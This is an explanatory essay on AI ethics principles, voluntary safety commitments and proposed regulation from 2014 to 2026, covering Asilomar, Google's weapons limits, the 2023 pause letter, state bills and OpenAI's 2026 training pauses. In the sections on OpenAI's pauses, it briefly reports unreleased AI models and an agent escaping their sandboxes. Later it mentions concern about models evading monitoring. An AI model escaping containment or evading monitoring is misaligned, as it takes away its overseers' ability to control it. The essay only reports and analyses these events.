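Unlike the gene therapy organisations, which wanted governments to strengthen existing bans, AI companies and researchers had few laws to strengthen when they began publishing ethical principles in the mid-2010s. A review of 36 prominent statements, cited in Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), found two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Critics called many such efforts ethics washing, meaning the adoption of ethical principles mainly to avoid binding rules. The charge has some support in the case of companies, but it fits badly with two of the best-known appeals by researchers, in which they asked governments for binding rules.

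### Principles without prohibitions

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition meant to develop best practices and improve public understanding of AI. Members did not agree to stop any particular kind of work. At the launch, the Partnership said that it did not intend to lobby governments. It also admitted civil society groups, but one of them, the human rights organisation Access Now, resigned in 2020, complaining that such groups had a shrinking role and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

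In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The organisers had drafted a list of principles from existing reports, and participants revised it in small groups. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. Such a high threshold favours principles that hardly anyone objects to.

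The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has gathered 5,720 signatures. Signers agree, for example, that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures". But the principles do not define those measures or name any experiment that signers must avoid, whereas Paul Berg's group named two kinds in 1974. The principles neither oppose nor request regulation, although they recommend research on how to update legal systems to keep pace with AI.

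### Promises with a concrete limit

Google announced its own principles on 7 June 2018. Besides seven general objectives, Google listed four applications that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
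- anything intended for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights.

Google's clearest limit was on weapons, but it said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

Protests by Google's employees best explain these limits. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Google withdrew from Maven, which Green describes as a chance to win billions of dollars in later defence contracts. The company did not mention legislation in its announcement. Its executives may also have hoped to forestall a law, but the staff revolt was reason enough to act.

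Six weeks later FLI released a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defines these as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition excludes drones under human control, so Project Maven would probably have fallen outside it. By the launch, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

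Many signers gave up nothing by making this promise. The organisations that signed include the Sisters of St. Francis and the International Institute of Scientific Meditation. The promise could have mattered more to Google's research chief Jeff Dean, DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, because Google wanted military customers.

The signers called for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" and said they were restraining themselves because these did not yet exist. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called the pledge a policy that politicians had failed to put into effect. The signers wanted a prohibition and presented voluntary limits as a stopgap until there was a law, as British embryologists had done in the 1980s while seeking legal permission for their work.

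In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments. Their methods can help create vaccines and drugs, but might also help somebody design a toxin. The signers thought the benefits of the current technology far outweighed the potential for harm. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, usually from DNA ordered for the purpose, so screening could catch a dangerous design before then, and the promise did not stop any research.

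The protein designers may have wanted to get ahead of regulation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden had told officials to write a screening standard for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA, so the signers were accepting a limit that the government was already moving to make a condition of grants. But scientists worried about misuse would have made the same promise, and there appears to be no admission like Ron Fouchier's to show which motive the signers had.

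### The ethics washing argument

Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, gave a 2018 essay the title *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, cite Wagner among several critics who see statements of principle as a manoeuvre to sidestep government regulation and avoid public scrutiny. Green assembles the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

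1. Scandals turn the public against technology companies and make new laws more likely.
2. Companies adopt principles such as fairness and transparency, which are too general to settle any real dispute. They do not give their ethics boards the power to veto a product.
3. They treat harm as a design problem. Engineers discuss how to build a system better, and the political questions of whether to build it and who should decide disappear from view.
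4. They pay for research and conferences, so many of the experts whom legislators might consult already see the problem in this way.
5. Companies can then present themselves as part of the solution, and binding rules seem less necessary.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab and collaborated with the Partnership on AI, wrote in December 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. He said the Partnership's recommendations consistently suited its corporate members by reducing political questions about criminal justice to technical ones. For instance, experts might debate how to make a defendant's risk score less biased without asking whether courts should score defendants at all.

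The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. His task was to develop "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, but industry representatives wanted a positive vision and removed the red lines.

The most direct evidence of motive comes from an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which Green quotes. Its researchers routinely heard people at industry events describe ethics as self-regulation "necessary to stave off increased governmental regulation". The motive was therefore common enough for people to discuss openly, but this evidence does not show who wrote which principles, or why.

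Ochigame's article divided the people it described. Some thought he had ignored the many scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harmful technology. Others with the same aims, including the internet scholar Safiya Noble, agreed with him and said their own work had never been "AI ethics" in the companies' sense.

### The comparison with 1975

Green traces the pattern back to the recombinant DNA conference, as do Blue and Hogan. In Green's view, the biologists redefined genetic engineering as a technical problem so that only they could credibly discuss it, and the removal of Metzinger's red lines resembles their decision to keep biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Blue and Hogan compare the two Asilomar meetings. Both were invitation-only and ended in published guidance that insiders had written without public input.

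They also find differences, most of which make the AI meeting look worse. The biologists were mainly publicly funded researchers discussing laboratory hazards they understood, whereas wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated the 2017 meeting. Berg warned in 2008 that it would be too late for this kind of self-governance once corporate scientists dominated a field. Berg's group asked for a halt before there were any rules, while FLI first asked for one six years after publishing its principles.

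The comparison between the 1975 and 2017 conferences is strongest on who took part and weaker on motive. Blue and Hogan write that much of the 2017 conference concerned "ways to circumvent regulation". But according to the description they quote, the session on law was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. Roger Dworkin heard scientists in 1975 say repeatedly that they had to avoid outside control, and Blue and Hogan offer no such testimony about 2017.

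*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) presents the 1975 recombinant DNA conference more favourably, as an example of experts cooperating to set shared standards. It cites the view that the conference's openness stimulated public interest and better-informed debate among policymakers. Stix coordinated the European expert group that Metzinger criticised. The alarm that followed the conference supports the paper's point about public interest, but it came with legislative bills that the biologists had not wanted.

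### Who opposed law and who asked for it

None of these groups used its principles or pledge to argue against legislation. The Partnership's founders, the Asilomar participants and Google left the matter open, and the protein designers mainly addressed one another. Only the signers of the weapons pledge demanded laws. Google's position in 2018 was more cautious than that of its own laboratory, DeepMind. According to the Arms Control Association, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed Google's promise and urged the company to support a treaty publicly, as DeepMind did by signing the pledge.

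A company that doesn't mention regulation may still be trying to forestall it, and its conduct elsewhere is better evidence. In a January 2019 paper on AI governance, Google argued that self-regulation and cooperation with government, within existing law, would be enough in the vast majority of cases. That comes close to using self-restraint as an argument against new laws. A year later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed regulation, though he wanted governments to build on existing rules.

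Companies also did things that were hard to reconcile with their principles. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk, and then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Green uses such cases to argue that the principles changed little. The cases are better evidence for that than for the claim that companies planned to prevent legislation, because a company can also break a promise it made sincerely.

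If ethical principles were meant to prevent regulation, they failed in Europe. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and banned some uses, including certain forms of social scoring, even though its expert group had dropped the red lines. The US Congress passed nothing comparable, but it also failed to pass a general privacy law in those years, so the principles may have had little to do with its inaction on AI.

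### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signers wrote that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if developers did not agree to a pause quickly. They also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI and legal liability for the harm it causes.

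A wish to forestall regulation cannot easily explain a call for a compulsory halt. The flu researchers stopped in 2012 partly because they feared that governments would stop them, whereas the signers of the pause letter used the threat of government action against developers who refused. Some signers may have had commercial reasons. The pause applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, so competitors could have used the six months to catch up with OpenAI. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

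The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading developer agreed to the pause and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading companies. Blue and Hogan argued that the pause failed because it conflicted with the industry's pursuit of profit.

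Some critics of the industry also opposed the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversold the technology and drew attention away from the companies responsible for existing harm. Blue and Hogan add that the letter offered society only a "chance to adapt" to AI, when the public should be helping to decide what to build. These objections concern which problem the letter chose and who defines it, and they do not show that the signers wanted to avoid law.

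Tegmark later said that one purpose had been to start a public conversation about the risks, and the letter did better at that. FLI went further in a 2025 statement with over 106,000 signatures, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it can be safe.

### Google's reversal and the test of the weapons pledge

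Google's four exclusions lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it replaced its principles with a version organised around innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI* gives reasons for the update but does not mention that the exclusions were removed. Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published frameworks that compancould treat as common standards. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Google believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

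National security is a more plausible reason than common standards for Google to have dropped its limit on weapons work. Common standards would be a persuasive reason if a public rule had replaced Google's private one, but the American framework that Google cited, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary and does not forbid work on weapons. Google has kept some of its earlier language, saying that its work will be consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will weigh benefits against risks. In 2018 it called its principles "concrete standards" but reserved the right to adapt them.

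On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that the agreement covers "all lawful use". More than 600 employees had written to protest, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A staff revolt had ended a military contract in 2018, but the 2026 protest did not prevent a broader deal. Google's old limits may have depended more on employees' bargaining power than on its principles.

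It is less clear whether the deal breaks the pledge DeepMind signed. According to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, which Reuters could not verify, the contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google says it remains committed to that position, but the contract gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions, so it can do little to enforce the wording. The 2018 signers promised not to "support" such weapons at all, and DeepMind cannot be sure of keeping that promise if Google cannot refuse particular uses of the system.

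Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned over the agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with stricter contract terms, which went no further after Hassabis passed it to policy staff. Turner also asked Dean to use his influence against the deal, and doubts that Dean did. This is one participant's account, though it is detailed and was written soon after the events. Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman in August (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Dean left Google. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October and gave military contracts as her reason (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in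 Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

The laws that the signers had requested still did not exist. When Google signed its contract, Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI, according to Axios. In September 2026, eight years after the pledge, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) records that California's legislature has endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles, but the resolution imposes no duties on developers.

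## Safety commitments by AI companies, 2023–2026

Most AI principles of the 2010s did not require companies to do anything specific. From July 2023, AI developers made more specific promises to test their models, protect them from theft and hold back any that proved too dangerous. Legislators soon proposed binding rules on the same subjects. Companies helped defeat the strictest proposals and were more willing to accept laws close to their own practice. By December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on AI development, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

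### The White House and Seoul promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments. The companies would:

- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using outside testers as well as their own;
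- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated content;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

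The commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or its existing rivals. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best model. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They thus presented the commitments as an interim measure rather than a substitute for law, though a company could say this and still work to prevent regulation.

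OpenAI was asking for regulation in 2023. In the statement *Governance of superintelligence*, its leaders wrote that the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight". They did not want governments to require licences or audits for weaker systems, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

In May 2024, leading developers made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS counts the Seoul terms among the mildest it examined and thinks they probably reflect negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

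A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, the company chooses abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against those thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or doesn't release it. This is almost pure self-regulation, because the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

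Anthropic published an early framework in 2023. Wildeford reported from the Paris summit in February 2025 that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published their own (*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*). They did so even though President Donald Trump had just returned to office and was moving federal policy towards deregulation, which suggests that the Seoul promise had some influence apart from federal pressure.

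### Compliance with the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

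OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%, or 52% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' final version. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, so its low score partly reflects a late start.

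Companies documented their protection of model weights less than any other commitment. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, so a failure to protect the weights could undo much of the other safety work. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, and that the commitment suits some signers poorly because they develop few models of their own.

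The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. The scores cannot show whether a company changed its behaviour because of its promise, since it may have planned the same tests anyway. If companies made promises to forestall regulation, one might expect them to neglect those that outsiders could not observe. The scores cannot be used to test this, because they are based on public documents and will be low for anything companies do in private.

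The companies reported good progress. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, obtained details from all the original signers except Inflection, which sent only a general statement. The companies said they tested new systems before release and shared what they learned. President Joe Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, agreed that they had kept their promise to publish test results with major new models. None of the companies' updates mentioned an audit.

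Former insiders were less satisfied. Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth".

Outside assessors also gave the later frameworks low ratings. CSIS cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. In a separate tracker of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

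### State bills and company opposition

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first serious attempt to regulate the most powerful models by state law. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rented out computing power.

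AI companies disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. Meta and Google objected, and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would probably have applied to his company xAI. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

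In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, ended up very similar. The table below, drawn mostly from CSIS, shows what happened to the main requirements.

| Requirement | Who proposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
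| Full shutdown of a model | California, in SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed the bill, and later bills in four states left the requirement out |
| No release of high-risk models | New York, in an early RAISE Act | Legislators removed it |
| Evaluation by outsiders | New York in an early draft, and California in a July 2025 amendment to SB 53 | Both states made it optional, but Illinois approved a bill that requires it |
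| Protection for whistleblowers | California and New York | California kept it, and New York removed it |
| A published safety framework | California, New York and Illinois | All three states approved it |

CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Illinois is a partial exception, because its requirement for outside evaluation went beyond what most companies had promised. CSIS attributes some of the deletions to industry opposition, but does not infer that companies had planned their voluntary frameworks to weaken legislation. The same few companies, researchers and campaign groups had advised on nearly all the rules CSIS compared, so the rules and the frameworks developed together.

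The laws also cover few developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above that level by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On those estimates, the two laws would apply only to xAI and OpenAI.

### Lobbying, campaign money and preemption

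Harris, who helped Californian legislators draft AI bills, told the Senate that technology companies work behind the scenes to weaken or block bills they dislike. He advised being sceptical of chief executives who say they want regulation. His testimony is direct evidence of lobbying, but it is about the technology industry in general and does not show why any particular company made its safety promises.

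In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary, so OpenAI was offering its own commitments as a reason for state law not to add to its duties, much as American biologists had cited the NIH guidelines in 1977. It also argued that a single national standard would be better than many state ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September.

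The companies and their leaders also funded opposing sides in elections. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned for a national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, expect AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms.

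Much of the dispute concerned federal preemption of state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year halt to state AI legislation but dropped it. Trump then ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill with safety rules like those of the states and a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan joined other representatives in introducing the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

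A company's support for federal preemption of state rules is weak evidence that it wants to forestall regulation, since the federal law could be strict. The evidence would be stronger if the company opposed state rules, said Congress should act instead, and then opposed strong rules in Congress too.

### Weaker promises and a withheld model

Companies can change their frameworks at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

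Anthropic's original 2023 policy set out the protections required for each level of dangerous ability. It committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put those protections in place. The 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic said instead that it might delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company kept testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the models it released. It added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

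Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The company also said that tests had proved less decisive than it had hoped, and that the federal government had not taken up safety as it had expected. The last reason suggests that Anthropic had written the original policy partly as a model for law. When no such law passed, the company was left with a burdensome promise that its rivals had not made. Wildeford had described this problem a year earlier as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be safer if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest.

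Two months after the revision, Anthropic still held back its model Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it, and that another company might have decided differently.

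Mythos also made regulation more likely. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order requiring companies to prove such models safe before release. The order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. By then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to federal testing before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier.

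### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety work. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the announcement.

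In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported this alongside resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Besides any safety benefit, a pause in training could free computing power for customers, but there is no evidence that the shortage prompted the idea.

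The threat of regulation was growing in the same weeks. On 15 September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a similar appeal to House leaders (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

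OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent had again escaped its sandbox. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause meant giving up work the company valued, which the White House commitments of 2023 had hardly required. The timing fits a wish to calm Congress, but the escape was also a good reason to stop, and there appears to be no admission like Ron Fouchier's in 2012 that fear of government action played a part. Before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

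Anthropic had meanwhile offered more outside scrutiny. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give independent evaluators the same access that its own risk staff have.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, illustrates the limits of such arrangements. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial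 one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed without seeing the redacted material.

### The proposal for capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Pachocki suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

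Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the model gave a probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text the model has not seen, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set score.

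On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improved, but would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

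Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why pretraining loss alone would be a poor limit.

A limit on loss does not capture what models learn in the second stage of training, which relies on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on ability, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

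Companies could also cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Kaplan thought they would give up almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still supported the limit as part of a wider scheme, and considered it harder to cheat than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

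The third objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. He said flawed training exercises of this kind had contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, which could make the next model a larger advance. Kaplan wanted developers to also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

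Although the two companies compete, their published reasons do not support the suspicion that each preferred a measure that would restrict the other. Pachocki had listed the neglect of later training among the weaknesses of his own proposal, and Kaplan wanted to add measures rather than replace one with another. Both companies also disclosed figures they had previously kept secret.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond voluntary limits by proposing principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that they include compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human control. In 2024 Amodei had said that compulsory safety testing would become necessary within a year or two.

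### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues described three bills on frontier AI in the first week of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft and the original FRONTIER Act had aimed for uniform national rules.

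- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft from Beyer and two colleagues would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models grow in capability.

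The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. Its power over the pace of development largely overlaps with the limits that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree among themselves. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. The White House has moved faster, giving leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

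Public oversight is already increasing, so a company that promises restraint now can hardly expect to prevent all of it. The company might still hope to influence which bill passes.

### Four explanations

A desire to avoid regulation best explains the lobbying against SB 1047 and OpenAI's request that voluntary agreements count as meeting state requirements. It also fits part of the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their frameworks in 2025 and early 2026, when federal regulation looked unlikely, and OpenAI paused and proposed limits when regulation looked likely again. But more capable models and several escapes in the later period could have produced the same restraint without any threat from Congress. The explanation fits Anthropic's public positions less well, since the company supported SB 53 and has asked for a stricter federal law.

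The rules that AI companies have supported mostly spare small developers. OpenAI's leaders opposed licences for weaker systems in 2023, and SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. A limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. Some critics suspect companies of wanting regulation because its costs would burden smaller competitors, or because a licence could stop a challenger just as it caught up. That suspicion would be stronger if companies asked for costly rules that applied to small developers, or for exemptions that only established companies could use.

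Wildeford sees voluntary practice more favourably, as a trial for law. Airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before regulators made them compulsory. Companies can discover which tests work, legislators can copy the useful ones, and courts can use common practice to decide whether a developer was negligent. The history of safety frameworks fits this account well, since companies wrote them before three states required them. But a trial should also show legislators what failed, and companies have often kept that evidence to themselves. Wildeford also doubts that there will be decades to develop rules for AI, as there were for aviation.

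Sincere alarm explains why OpenAI stopped valuable work and Anthropic withheld Mythos. Even a frightened company might drop an unconditional promise, as Anthropic did, if it believed that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead.

The fate of the bills could help to separate these explanations, because they predict different conduct.

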